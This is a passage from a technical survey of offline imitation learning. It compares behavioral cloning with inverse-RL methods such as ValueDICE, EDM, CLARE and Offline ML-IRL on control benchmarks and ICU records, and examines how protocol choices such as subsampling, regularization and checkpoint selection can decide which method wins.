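Jarrett and colleagues published numerical scores for two inverse methods that help in judging these results. The first, reward-regularized classification (RCAL), minimizes

BC's log loss + 0.01 · (a penalty that pushes the implied reward toward zero).

This is almost the objective of offline IQ-Learn. The second, the deep successor feature network (DSFN), comes closer to what most people mean by inverse reinforcement learning. Like the algorithm of Abbeel and Ng, it looks for reward weights w that maximize the margin by which the expert outscores other policies,

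w · (expert's feature expectations − other policy's feature expectations),

and then learns a policy for the resulting reward. It has no rollouts, so a network estimates the other policies' feature expectations from the fixed data.

Jarrett and colleagues ran each method 50 times, with 10 sets of demonstrations and 5 random initializations of the network. They added the Atari shooting game BeamRider. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is the demonstrator's.

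| Task | Demonstrations | BC | RCAL | DSFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Acrobot | 7 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Acrobot | 15 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| CartPole | 1 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| CartPole | 7 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| CartPole | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| LunarLander | 1 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LunarLander | 7 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| LunarLander | 15 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
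| BeamRider | 1 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| BeamRider | 7 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| BeamRider | 15 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The explicit reward search never clearly beats BC and usually performs far worse. Jarrett and colleagues see this as support for their view that adapting online methods to fixed data is a poor approach, since DSFN has to predict entire next states from the demonstrations.

RCAL's results are harder to interpret. With one demonstration, it did worse than BC on the three small tasks, where IQ-Learn supposedly has its largest advantage. With seven or more demonstrations, RCAL and BC usually performed similarly. RCAL did better than BC on BeamRider at every dataset size, but the individual differences are uncertain because the standard errors are between about 0.17 and 0.28.

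Two nearly identical objectives gave quite different results compared with BC on the same tasks. The form and weight of the penalty may explain this, since squaring penalizes large implied rewards much more than small ones. But the experiments also used different experts, learning rates and training lengths, and Garg and colleagues did not include RCAL in their offline comparison. Without a direct comparison, it's difficult to attribute IQ-Learn's advantage to inferring a reward.

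Jarrett and colleagues' own method, energy-based distribution matching (EDM), had the highest average, or tied for it, in every row. With three CartPole demonstrations, it scored 0.90 and BC scored 0.61.

### Protocol choices that can decide the winner

Experimenters must first choose how much data each demonstration contains. Chan and van der Schaar kept only every 20th step in CartPole and Acrobot and every 5th in LunarLander, as did Garg and colleagues. This practice, called subsampling, makes the benchmark harder. A perfect CartPole episode lasts 500 steps, so subsampling leaves 25 state-action pairs. An Acrobot demonstration takes roughly 90 steps, which leaves four or five pairs.

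Subsampling hurts BC because it leaves less data and larger gaps between the recorded states. But someone who had recorded a complete demonstration would have no reason to discard 95 percent of it before training. Beating BC on subsampled data is evidence about learning from a few scattered decisions, and the advantage may not carry over to one complete trajectory. Chang and colleagues observed that BC can already imitate the expert from one complete trajectory on several simulated running and walking tasks.

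Subsampling also makes "next state" ambiguous for methods that use it. If the experimenter stores the true next state with each retained pair, an inverse method trains on about twice as many states as BC. If the experimenter uses the next retained state, it comes 20 steps later, and the one-step relation between Q and reward no longer holds. This choice alone could make two implementations of the same objective give different results.

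The strength of the BC baseline matters just as much. IQ-Learn, AVRIL and RCAL all add a regularizer to BC's loss, so a fair comparison would give BC a well-chosen regularizer of its own, such as a limit on the size of the network's weights. Jarrett and colleagues obtained their BC baseline by deleting the extra term from EDM and leaving the rest unchanged. They trained for 10,000 updates on batches of 64 pairs. With a dataset of 25 pairs, that means using each pair more than 25,000 times, and an unregularized network can easily overfit. Wulfmeier and colleagues included a BC baseline with an entropy bonus in their language experiments, which makes their smaller gain more informative.

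Published BC scores on similar tasks also vary widely. On the simulated hopper, Garg and colleagues report 1,345 for BC with 10 complete demonstrations and 3,533 for the expert. This is hard to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' observation about single trajectories, which also covers the hopper. The experts and code differ, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But a difference that large between two versions of BC could easily exceed the difference between BC and an inverse method.

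Another choice is whether the learned policy samples its actions at test time or always takes the most probable one. Suppose a CartPole policy gives the expert's action a probability of 98 percent in every state. It makes about 10 wrong pushes in 500 steps if it samples, and none if it takes the most probable action. Sampling therefore penalizes a policy for its uncertainty even when its most probable action is always the expert's.

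Settings that have little to do with rewards affect this uncertainty. IQ-Learn's published settings include an entropy coefficient of 0.01, which in soft Q-learning means dividing Q by 0.01 before exponentiating. Two actions whose Q-values differ by 0.05 then have odds of about 148 to 1, compared with nearly even odds at a coefficient of 1. An experiment that samples actions could therefore favor a method because its policy is sharper. Reporting scores for both sampled and most probable actions would reveal this. Taking the most probable action is the natural choice when the expert is deterministic, but sampling may better imitate an expert who mixes actions on purpose.

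The last choice is whether to use the simulator to select which saved version of the network goes into the final test. Suppose the saved versions' returns average 70 percent of the expert's, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten such versions will score about 85 percent on average. A strictly offline learner can't get those extra 15 points, because finding the best version requires rollouts. Selecting versions this way also favors unstable methods, because their returns vary more.

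Chan and van der Schaar, like Garg and colleagues, trained each method to convergence, which avoided the crudest form of this problem, but tuning raises a milder form of it. Chan and van der Schaar tuned each method's learning rate separately, and Garg and colleagues found that the best entropy coefficient depended on the environment. If they used simulated returns to choose these settings, a learner without rollouts couldn't have done the same.

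The obvious offline substitute is to choose the version with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations. This works if a lower loss goes with a higher return, but Simchowitz and colleagues found a case in which performance in rollouts worsened while the held-out loss fell. Fixing every setting in advance, or tuning on one group of tasks and testing on another, would be a stricter protocol.

### Hospital records

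In medicine, researchers cannot run an untested policy on patients for 300 episodes. The standard dataset is MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive care records. Jarrett and colleagues selected 5,833 patients who received antibiotics, mechanical ventilation or both. Each step is one day, and each patient's trajectory has at most 20 steps. The state consists of 28 measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and white blood cell count, from each of the past two days. In the two-action version, the learner decides only whether to ventilate the patient. In the four-action version, it also decides whether to give antibiotics.

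The clinicians are the experts. The methods train on 4,666 patients and predict the clinicians' actions for the other 1,167. Jarrett and colleagues repeated this with 10 different splits. They report accuracy and the AUC, which with two possible actions is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen ventilated case above a randomly chosen unventilated one.

| Method | Accuracy, 2 actions | AUC, 2 actions | Accuracy, 4 actions | AUC, 4 actions |
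|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.861 | 0.914 | 0.696 | 0.859 |
| RCAL | 0.872 | 0.911 | 0.701 | 0.864 |
| DSFN | 0.865 | 0.906 | 0.682 | 0.857 |
| ValueDICE | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.707 | 0.864 |
| EDM | 0.891 | 0.922 | 0.720 | 0.873 |

With two actions, EDM agreed with the clinicians on about three more decisions per 100 than BC did, a difference of roughly twice the combined standard error. The methods were closer in AUC.

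Chan and van der Schaar used the same records and reported that AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision in both versions. The scores were again close. On the ventilator decision, all seven policies they compared, including BC and EDM, had AUCs between 0.904 and 0.920.

Chan and van der Schaar also tested a policy trained in two stages. They took the reward that AVRIL had learned, treated it as the true one and used offline reinforcement learning to find a policy for it. This policy, which relied on the reward alone, agreed with the clinicians less often than AVRIL's own policy, which is trained directly on the recorded actions. They attribute the lower agreement to the difficulty of offline reinforcement learning with a learned reward.

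They value the reward mainly because people can inspect it. For an otherwise average patient, the learned reward for ventilation rose as blood oxygen fell. In a simpler version with a linear reward, blood pressure had the largest weight. A clinician can check whether such patterns make sense, which is much harder to do with the weights of a cloned policy.

Islam later built several methods on EDM. One of them, EM-EDM, sorts the demonstrations into groups that seem to reflect different rewards and fits a policy to each group. Another, THEMES, also lets the reward change within a trajectory. Islam reports that THEMES outperformed all of its baselines, including BC, on three clinical datasets and one from tutoring software. Even if the gain is real, it may come from replacing a single policy with several specialized ones, which BC could also do by grouping the demonstrations and cloning each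 group. Islam's most recent method, CCHAL, also uses trajectories that ended in failure, so its results fall outside the demonstrations-only setting.

### Agreement with clinicians and outcomes for patients

Action agreement is a poor substitute for return because it measures errors only in the states that the clinicians' decisions produced. It therefore cannot detect compounding error, which is the problem in the cliff task and the main reason to consider inverse methods.

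The agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally. Suppose one policy keeps 10 percent of patients on a ventilator for a harmless extra day, and another fails to ventilate 1 percent of patients who need it. The second policy has the higher agreement rate, 99 percent versus 90 percent, but its errors may be fatal.

The measure favors methods trained to predict actions, because it is close to BC's training objective applied to new patients. A method that recovered the clinicians' goals perfectly could still score badly. Suppose two treatments were equally good and clinicians chose the first 80 percent of the time. A method that learned only the reward would have no basis for choosing between them, and if it picked at random it would agree with the clinicians 50 percent of the time. A classifier that always predicted the more common choice would agree 80 percent of the time, though patients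 would do equally well under either method. DSFN's low agreement on the records is therefore weaker evidence against it than its low returns on the control tasks.

When an inverse method scores higher than behavioral cloning on action agreement, as AVRIL and EDM did, it is most likely because its extra terms make it a better classifier. That is useful for predicting what clinicians do. To estimate what would happen to patients, researchers would need an agreed measure of outcomes and some form of off-policy evaluation.

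Education allows a more direct test because trying out a policy is less dangerous. Islam ran a classroom trial with software that teaches probability. In the StuEDM condition, students chose how to work on each problem, and an EDM policy overrode choices that differed from its own. StuEDM students did significantly better on the final test than those in a condition designed by teaching experts without adaptive guidance. After adjustment for earlier test scores, they also did better than students in a condition where the overriding policy came from conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method. The Q-learning policy was trained on a much larger set of past records and overrode students' choices more than twice as often.

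The trial measured real outcomes, which the hospital comparisons did not, and it shows that a policy learned offline from a small set of demonstrations can help people. But it had no BC condition, and a cloned policy trained on the same demonstrations might have overruled students in most of the same places.

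## Two reported wins over behavioral cloning, re-examined

Several of the inverse methods in the previous section add a term to BC's loss, so a higher score could come from the inferred reward or from less overfitting. Other researchers have examined this question closely for ValueDICE and energy-based distribution matching (EDM), whose original papers reported better offline results than BC. ValueDICE matches the expert's occupancy through a value function, and EDM adds a model of the expert's states to BC.

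### How ValueDICE removes the rollouts

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, set out to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the learner's occupancy dᴸ and the expert's occupancy dᴱ. This divergence is the average of log(dᴸ/dᴱ) over the state-action pairs the learner visits, so computing it directly takes rollouts. They start from an equivalent expression:

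−KL(dᴸ, dᴱ) = the minimum over functions x of: log(average of exp x(s, a) over the expert's pairs) − (average of x(s, a) over the learner's pairs).

The best x equals log(dᴸ/dᴱ) up to a constant. It is high for pairs that the learner visits too often, so it acts as a cost.

The second average still requires rollouts. To remove it, Kostrikov and colleagues write x as the difference between successive values of another function ν:

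x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ · (expected ν at the next state and the learner's action there).

As in IQ-Learn, these differences cancel along the learner's trajectories, and only ν at the start remains. With one recorded next state standing in for the expectation, the objective becomes

log(average over recorded steps of exp[ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′)]) − (1 − γ) · (average of ν(s₀, a₀)),

where a′ and a₀ are the learner's own actions in the recorded states s′ and s₀. The critic chooses ν to minimize this quantity, and the policy tries to maximize it. At the optimum, ν is the total future cost the learner can expect, so −ν is a value function and the policy improves by choosing actions with a low ν. ValueDICE therefore infers values and a policy together, without a separate reinforcement learning run.

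Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the benefit with states arranged in a ring, where the learner can move clockwise or counterclockwise. The demonstrations cover three neighboring states, and ValueDICE learns to return to them from all the others, where BC has no data. But the objective above doesn't include the policy's actions in states missing from the demonstrations, so ValueDICE presumably also had transitions from the rest of the ring.

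Most of their other experiments used locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and allowed interaction with the environment. BC also recovered the expert's performance with ten demonstrations, but usually not with one. The only offline comparison is in an appendix. ValueDICE outperformed BC there when given one trajectory, even though BC had the same regularization as the ValueDICE policy.

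### What the objective can learn offline

In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) reproduced the offline result and investigated its cause. They point out that the offline objective includes only states the expert visited. Matching occupancies has known advantages for a learner that can find out what happens in other states, but they argue that an offline learner can't have them.

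Their first theorem covers the tabular case with γ = 0, where the objective reduces to

log(average of exp ν(s, a) over recorded pairs) − (average of ν(s, learner's action) over recorded states).

Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner gives a probability of 0.1 to some other action in a recorded state. The critic can lower the objective without limit by raising ν at that action, because the first term doesn't contain that value. A learner that always takes the recorded action avoids this, because both terms then involve the same values of ν. For such a learner, the objective is never negative and is zero when ν is constant, so BC's policy is optimal. Li and colleagues call it one of the optimal solutions because the objective doesn't depend on the policy's actions in unrecorded states.

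Setting γ to 0, as the theorem does, removes the future from the problem, but ValueDICE could still outperform unregularized BC when Li and colleagues ran it that way. Its advantage in those runs therefore didn't come from looking ahead. They also tracked BC's loss, the squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's, while training ordinary ValueDICE, and found the two methods closely related by that measure.

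Li and colleagues expect the result to hold for γ above 0 but found it technically difficult to prove. They turned instead to a different way of matching occupancies, which minimizes

the sum over time steps and state-action pairs of |learner's occupancy − recorded occupancy|.

This is the ℓ₁ distance. They chose it because the KL divergence isn't well defined when one distribution gives zero probability to a pair that has positive probability under the other. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a finite horizon, a deterministic expert and a single demonstration. It also requires the policy to choose uniformly at random in every unrecorded state, to represent the offline learner's ignorance. According to the theorem, BC's policy is the unique optimum under these conditions.

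With one demonstration, the distance at each time step is 2 × (1 − the probability that the learner is in the recorded state and takes the recorded action). If transitions are deterministic and the learner starts in the recorded starting state, copying every action keeps it on the recorded path and makes the total distance zero. Departing from the recording at any step makes the total positive, so the theorem holds.

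The claim can fail when transitions are random. The proof compares a departure from the expert with its effect on one later step, but the objective sums over all later steps. Suppose an episode has three steps, and the expert's first action leads to the recorded second state with probability 0.1, while a different action always leads there. A learner that misses that state can never return to the recorded path. BC's distance is 0 at the first step and 1.8 at each of the other two, for a total of 3.6. The policy that takes the other action first has a distance of 2 at the first step and 0 afterward, for a total of 2. It matches the recording more closely than BC because it contradicts the expert's first action, much like the reward-matching learner that stayed in the wrong state in the earlier two-state example.

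This counterexample doesn't give an offline learner a way to beat BC. To prefer the other action, the learner would have to know where it leads, which the single demonstration doesn't show. That action also might not earn a higher return. The MuJoCo tasks have almost deterministic transitions, so the sound version of the theorem is the one relevant to the experiments. Li and colleagues conjecture that the equivalence extends to other adversarial imitation methods, the family that includes GAIL, but they haven't proved this or a version for neural networks.

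### Weight decay

If ValueDICE reduces to BC, its higher scores still need an explanation, and Li and colleagues found one in the training curves. BC did well early in training and then got worse, a typical sign of overfitting to a small dataset. Even a small amount of weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the network's weights, brought BC level with ValueDICE. Trained on one complete trajectory, both came close to the expert's performance.

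ValueDICE also depends on orthogonal regularization, which discourages the weight vectors within a layer from pointing in similar directions. The published settings include it, and ValueDICE performed poorly when Li and colleagues removed it.

Regularization doesn't fully account for the original comparison, because Kostrikov and colleagues had given BC the same orthogonal penalty. Their BC network used the same hidden layers to predict both the action and how much to randomize it, a design that Li and colleagues report seriously hurt BC. Li and colleagues' own version outputs a single action and trains on squared error, with the same layer sizes and optimizer as ValueDICE. Similar implementation choices might also explain the low hopper score that Garg and colleagues reported for BC with ten complete demonstrations.

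The evidence consists of learning curves averaged over five random seeds, so it better supports the claim that the methods perform about equally well than an exact ranking. ValueDICE did beat the BC baselines it was originally compared with, but its advantage disappeared against a better-regularized BC, which leaves little reason to attribute that advantage to occupancy matching.

### Why one trajectory is enough for BC on these tasks

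BC's success with one trajectory seems to conflict with the theory of compounding error. Li and colleagues attribute this success to the nearly deterministic transitions and narrow range of starting states in the MuJoCo locomotion tasks.

In a tabular problem with deterministic transitions and complete demonstrations, if an episode begins in a recorded state, BC takes the recorded action, reaches the next recorded state, and continues this way to the end. It can go wrong only when an episode begins in an unrecorded state. If 5 percent of episodes do, BC loses at most 5 percent of the available reward. In general, the bound on the loss with n demonstrations is of order |S|H/n, compared with |S|H²/n when transitions are random, and it is smaller still if there are few possible starting states.

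A simulated walker never returns to exactly the same state, so the argument applies only approximately. Its actions will be slightly wrong, and the tabular bound doesn't rule out the exponential error growth that Simchowitz and colleagues found in deterministic systems.

Subsampling removes BC's advantage because the learner no longer has a complete path to follow. Li and colleagues attribute BC's poor reputation on these tasks to earlier papers that subsampled the demonstrations. They recommend that researchers state which kind of data they use, and that new benchmarks include random transitions and more varied starting states.

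### Where ValueDICE fails

Subsampling also hurts ValueDICE. Li and colleagues trained it on ten trajectories, keeping only every 20th step, and let it interact with the environment. It failed, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), an older method that also matches occupancies, still worked. With a complete trajectory, the ValueDICE curves looked much the same with and without interaction, which suggests that its performance had depended on its similarity to BC.

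Li and colleagues blame the optimization. ValueDICE trains ν on differences between its own successive values, which can make a neural network diverge. DAC stabilizes this process with a target network, a second copy of the value network that changes more slowly. Because the learner had rollouts in this test, the result is evidence that the training procedure is fragile, but it doesn't measure how ValueDICE would compare with BC offline on the same subsampled data.

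Jarrett and colleagues tested ValueDICE offline on tasks with discrete actions, which required changing the policy's output layer. On LunarLander with 15 demonstrations, ValueDICE scored 0.42 and BC scored 0.97, on a scale where the demonstrator scores 1. On CartPole with three demonstrations, ValueDICE did somewhat better than BC, 0.74 to 0.61. The LunarLander failure may be due more to the changed output layer than to the objective.

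The choice of demonstrator matters too. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tests ValueDICE on HalfCheetah demonstrations from policies trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms, and reports that ValueDICE can fail to learn the expert's policy from some of these demonstrations.

Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, trace some of the problems to the formula. Its logarithm is outside an average, so gradient estimates from small batches are biased. The substitution with ν also relies on an assumption they say rarely holds in training. Their replacement, SoftDICE, recovers the expert's policy offline from one trajectory. That is not enough to show an advantage over BC, because Li and colleagues found that regularized BC nearly does the same on MuJoCo tasks.

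### Energy-based distribution matching

Jarrett and colleagues also wanted the learner's occupancy to match the expert's, but without a critic or an intermediate reward. They split the loss into two parts:

−(average of log π(a | s) over recorded pairs) − (average of log ρ(s) over recorded states),

where ρ is the distribution of states that the learner visits. The first part is BC's log loss. The second would penalize a policy that seldom reaches the expert's states, but evaluating it takes rollouts.

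EDM substitutes a model of ρ that it reads off the policy network. For each state, such a network outputs one number f(s, a) per action, and the policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp f(s, a). As with IQ-Learn's Q-values, the overall level of these numbers in a state doesn't affect the policy. EDM uses this spare freedom to represent how common the state is:

ρ(s) ∝ the sum over actions of exp f(s, a).

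A state with outputs (11, 12) then has the same policy as one with outputs (1, 2) but a much higher modeled density. The method takes its name from physics, where the negative logarithm of that sum would be the state's energy.

Training raises the modeled density at recorded states and lowers it at states to which the model currently assigns high density. To find these high-density states, EDM starts from a random or previously generated state and takes 20 small noisy steps toward higher modeled density. The two parts of the loss together amount to fitting a joint density, proportional to exp f(s, a), to the recorded pairs, whereas BC fits only the probability of the action given the state. Jarrett and colleagues note that f can also be read as a soft Q function, which implies some reward, but EDM never computes that reward.

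The table shows average returns on the control tasks, where 0 is a random policy and 1 the demonstrator.

| Task | Demonstrations | BC | ValueDICE | EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Acrobot | 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Acrobot | 10 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| CartPole | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| CartPole | 3 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| CartPole | 10 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
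| LunarLander | 1 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| LunarLander | 3 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| LunarLander | 10 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| BeamRider | 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| BeamRider | 3 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| BeamRider | 10 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

The clearest gain over BC is on CartPole, where the difference with three demonstrations is about five times its standard error. On BeamRider the gaps are large but uncertain, at most about two standard errors each. On LunarLander they are well within the noise. The BC baseline was EDM without the density term, so that term very likely caused the CartPole gain.

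In another CartPole test, Jarrett and colleagues gave EDM one trajectory with actions, plus additional expert states without actions. Its return rose as they added up to seven times the original number of states, though less than it would have with more complete demonstrations. Plain BC can't use states without actions.

### A density that ignores the dynamics

The year EDM appeared, an anonymous reviewer of Jarrett and colleagues' paper objected that the states a policy visits depend on the environment's transitions, which the energy model does not include. *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) developed this objection with examples.

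If every action leaves the learner where it is, the learner spends the whole episode in the starting state, but the energy model can still spread its density evenly over all states. More generally, subtracting the logarithm of the sum of exp f(s, a) over actions from every output in a state makes the modeled density uniform and leaves the policy unchanged. The modeled density can therefore vary freely while the policy and the true state distribution stay the same, so minimizing the EDM loss doesn't guarantee that the learner will visit the expert's states.

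Their second objection is that the density term can pull the policy away from the expert even with unlimited data. Their example has two states, two actions and a single parameter θ. The policy chooses the second action with odds of exp θ to 1 in the first state and exp(θ/2) to 1 in the second. The expert has θ = 1, so BC can represent it exactly.

At θ = 1, BC's average gradient is zero because the policy is already right. But this θ also fixes the model's density, which gives the first state a share of 58 percent. The expert's real share depends on the transitions and could be anything. Unless it is also 58 percent, the density term moves θ away from 1. If the expert spends all its time in the second state, for example, the combined loss is lowest at θ ≈ −0.39. The learner then chooses the second action in that state 45 percent of the time, compared with the expert's 62 percent, however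 many demonstrations it has.

Swamy and colleagues also start the learner at θ = 0 and show that the density term's gradient at the second state points away from the expert. But BC's term points toward the expert, and the combined gradient points away only if the expert spends less than about 15 percent of its time in the first state. The theorem about θ = 1 is stronger because it shows that the expert's policy is not a stationary point of the full loss.

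The example fixes the output for the first action at 0, which removes the freedom that EDM relies on. If a network can add a constant to all its outputs in a state, chosen separately for each state, it can fit the expert's state distribution without changing the policy, and the bias disappears. Jarrett and colleagues make this argument when they claim that the density term adds no bias. But then the term also doesn't change the best policy in the recorded states. It can improve the policy only through limits on the network or on training, and nothing about the environment ensures that this influence helps.

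Swamy and colleagues say that Jarrett and colleagues responded with a blog post acknowledging the notational problem. The published EDM paper already concedes much of the substance of the criticism, stating that the policy and the modeled density are linked through shared parameters and no longer through the dynamics. It describes the benefit as a form of multitask learning, in which a network learns better features by solving two problems at once.

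The critique contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that the bias matters in practice or explain the CartPole gain. The same NeurIPS reviewer suggested that the gain arises because a network with two hidden layers of 64 units overfits, and that BC would do well on these tasks with a simple linear or kernel policy. The reviewer later complained that the response defended the shared architecture as standard practice without settling the point. A comparison with weight decay, like the one Li and colleagues ran for ValueDICE, would help show whether EDM does more than regularize BC.

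### States missing from the demonstrations

The two methods share a weakness in states outside the recorded data. If the policy and the critic have a separate entry for every state, offline ValueDICE assigns the same score to any two policies that agree on the recorded states. EDM also evaluates its network at states it generates during training, but only to lower their density. It can do so by subtracting the same amount from all outputs, which favors no action over another. In practice, each training step lowers the output of the most likely action most, so it probably makes the policy less certain in those states. That may be useful regularization, but it doesn't identify which action leads back to the expert's path.

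As with IQ-Learn, any gain over BC must then come from how the network generalizes. Regularization is the simplest explanation, but not the only one. In the CartPole test by Garg and colleagues, removing the next state from IQ-Learn made training unstable, whereas ValueDICE still worked without it. Linking successive states may therefore help some networks find better features, even though it provides no information about untried actions.

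*Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) combines BC with a condition on how recorded states and actions follow one another, and uses neural networks to estimate the probabilities involved. It reports results as good as or much better than those of other offline methods on classic control and MuJoCo tasks. The method uses neither an inferred reward nor supplementary data, so it too needs a comparison with well-regularized BC.

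The argument from missing states doesn't cover a learner whose function class ties those states to the recorded ones. Suppose an expert on a number line walks from 3 to 7 and stops. The learner considers only value functions of the form

Q(s, a) = −(distance from the goal after taking action a in s),

with an unknown goal. The demonstration identifies the goal as 7, and the learner will correctly turn left at 9, where the expert never went. Li and colleagues' theorems don't rule this out, because they treat every state separately.

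But the learner could do this only because its formula contained the effect of each action. If the controls were reversed beyond 7, the demonstration would look the same, but the learner would walk away from the goal. BC could also use the same assumption by choosing among policies that walk toward some fixed point. A value-based learner could still have an advantage if the values are simple and the resulting policy is hard to describe directly.

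## Experiments with added data from other policies

In the number-line example, the learner could act correctly at 9 because its formula included the effect of each action. Recorded transitions from other policies can supply that information instead. They may also contain good actions that behavioral cloning (BC) could copy, so the most informative experiments include a version of BC that uses the added data.

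Most experiments of this kind use D4RL, a public collection of data from simulated control tasks. Its "medium" datasets contain a million transitions from a partly trained policy. The "medium-replay" datasets contain all the transitions recorded while a policy trained up to a set level of performance, and the "medium-expert" datasets combine a million medium transitions with a million from an expert-level policy. Researchers hide the rewards from the algorithm and give it a few expert trajectories. They often normalize scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets about 100.

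### Planning in a learned model

Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023), introduced a method called Offline ML-IRL. It first trains several neural networks to predict the next state, each with an estimate of its own uncertainty. The largest of these estimates becomes a penalty, as in MILO. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy with offline reinforcement learning for 20 simulated episodes, using the current reward minus the penalty, plus a bonus for randomness.
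2. Pick a recorded expert trajectory and simulate a trajectory of the current policy in the model.
3. Adjust the reward so that the expert's trajectory earns more and the simulated one earns less.

These updates approximately maximize the likelihood of the expert's actions, so the objective is almost the same as BC's. However, BC can choose any policy its network can represent, while Offline ML-IRL considers only policies that are optimal in the learned model for some reward.

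This restriction has no effect if the reward can be any function. As with the coherent imitation method, every policy π is optimal for the reward log π(a | s) when there is a bonus for randomness. Adding the penalty back to that reward cancels it, so the same result holds here whatever the model predicts. With a flexible enough reward network, Offline ML-IRL could therefore return BC's policy. It can improve on BC only if the reward network generalizes more usefully than a policy network, or if training stops before the optimum.

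Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three locomotion tasks with 1, 5 or 10 complete expert trajectories, each 1,000 steps long. The table shows average returns over six random seeds for 1 and 10 trajectories.

| Task | Expert trajectories | BC | Offline ML-IRL, medium | Offline ML-IRL, medium-replay | Offline ML-IRL, medium-expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 844 | 1,751 | 2,395 | 3,366 | 3,534 |
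| Hopper | 10 | 3,237 | 2,461 | 2,890 | 3,351 | 3,513 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,799 | 7,690 | 9,313 | 10,812 | 12,108 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 4,936 | 7,706 | 9,383 | 11,276 | 12,156 |
| Walker2d | 1 | 1,248 | 4,122 | 4,101 | 4,049 | 5,284 |
| Walker2d | 10 | 2,823 | 4,195 | 4,093 | 4,364 | 5,366 |

With one expert trajectory, Offline ML-IRL beat BC in every case. With ten, BC did better on Hopper unless the supplementary data included expert-level transitions. On HalfCheetah, nine more expert trajectories added only 16 points to Offline ML-IRL's score with medium data, while switching from medium to medium-expert data added about 3,100. Medium-replay data also worked better than medium data on HalfCheetah and Hopper, even though they include transitions from early in training, when the policy performed poorly. A policy still in training produces more varied behavior than a fixed one, so these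 data probably covered more of the states and actions the model needed to predict.

Zeng and colleagues trained the BC baseline on only the expert demonstrations to improve its performance, and this does prevent it from copying mediocre actions. But the medium-expert datasets contain a million transitions from an expert-level policy, and a BC variant that could identify them would have a thousand times as much expert data as a single trajectory provides. The baseline itself may also be weak. With one complete trajectory, it earned about 24 percent of the expert's return on each task, while the regularized BC of Li and colleagues came close to the expert on similar tasks. The experts differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

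### Caution built into the reward

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also plans in a learned model but builds the caution into the reward. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning raises the reward on the expert's state-action pairs and lowers it on the learner's simulated pairs. CLARE reweights the recorded pairs according to the model's uncertainty. It removes the weight of expert pairs where the model is uncertain and spreads that weight evenly over all recorded pairs, from any policy, where the model is confident.

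Suppose there are 5,000 expert pairs and 5,000 pairs from another policy, and the model is confident about 4,500 of the expert pairs and 3,500 of the others. CLARE takes the 10 percent of the weight that was on the 500 uncertain expert pairs and spreads it over the 8,000 confident pairs. About 4 percent of CLARE's target behavior then comes from the other policy.

Yue and colleagues trained each method on 10,000 pairs in total and averaged the results over seven random seeds. The pairs came either entirely from the expert or half from the expert and half from a medium or random policy.

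| Task | CLARE, half random | BC, half random | CLARE, half medium | BC, half medium | CLARE, all expert | BC, all expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,874 | 18 | 3,613 | 1,674 | 4,991 | 1,666 |
| Hopper | 1,892 | 110 | 2,135 | 947 | 2,605 | 1,436 |
| Ant | 1,960 | −428 | 3,879 | 2,146 | 3,940 | 1,798 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,114 | −87 | 4,889 | 2,375 | 4,975 | 242 |

BC's near-zero scores when half the data was random suggest that it copied the random actions along with the expert's. Its scores with expert data alone are harder to explain. On HalfCheetah, BC scored 242 from 10,000 expert pairs, while Zeng and colleagues' BC scored 4,936 from the same number of pairs (ten trajectories), and the two experts were of similar strength. The margin over BC is therefore weak evidence of the value of inferring a reward.

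A more useful comparison is with another inverse method, for which Yue and colleagues combined standard inverse reinforcement learning with COMBO, an existing model-based method for offline reinforcement learning. The combination never scored above 114 on any task or dataset, so a model and a learned reward were not enough for good performance.

CLARE did worse than BC on HalfCheetah and Walker2d when Zeng and colleagues ran it with one expert trajectory and the full D4RL datasets. It scored below 350 on HalfCheetah and below 550 on Walker2d, whichever dataset was added. They explain that CLARE ends up matching all the recorded behavior, most of which is not the expert's. The weighting rule makes this plausible. If the model's uncertainty is high for 900 of 1,000 expert pairs and low for most of a million others, almost 90 percent of the weight moves to other policies' behavior. Yue and colleagues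 had avoided this by using equal amounts of expert and other data.

### Rewards from a classifier

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, do without a transition model. Their method, Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL), has three steps:

1. Train a classifier R(s) to output 1 for states in the demonstrations and 0 for states in the supplementary data.
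2. Use the classifier's output as the reward for every recorded step.
3. Run offline reinforcement learning on the labeled data.

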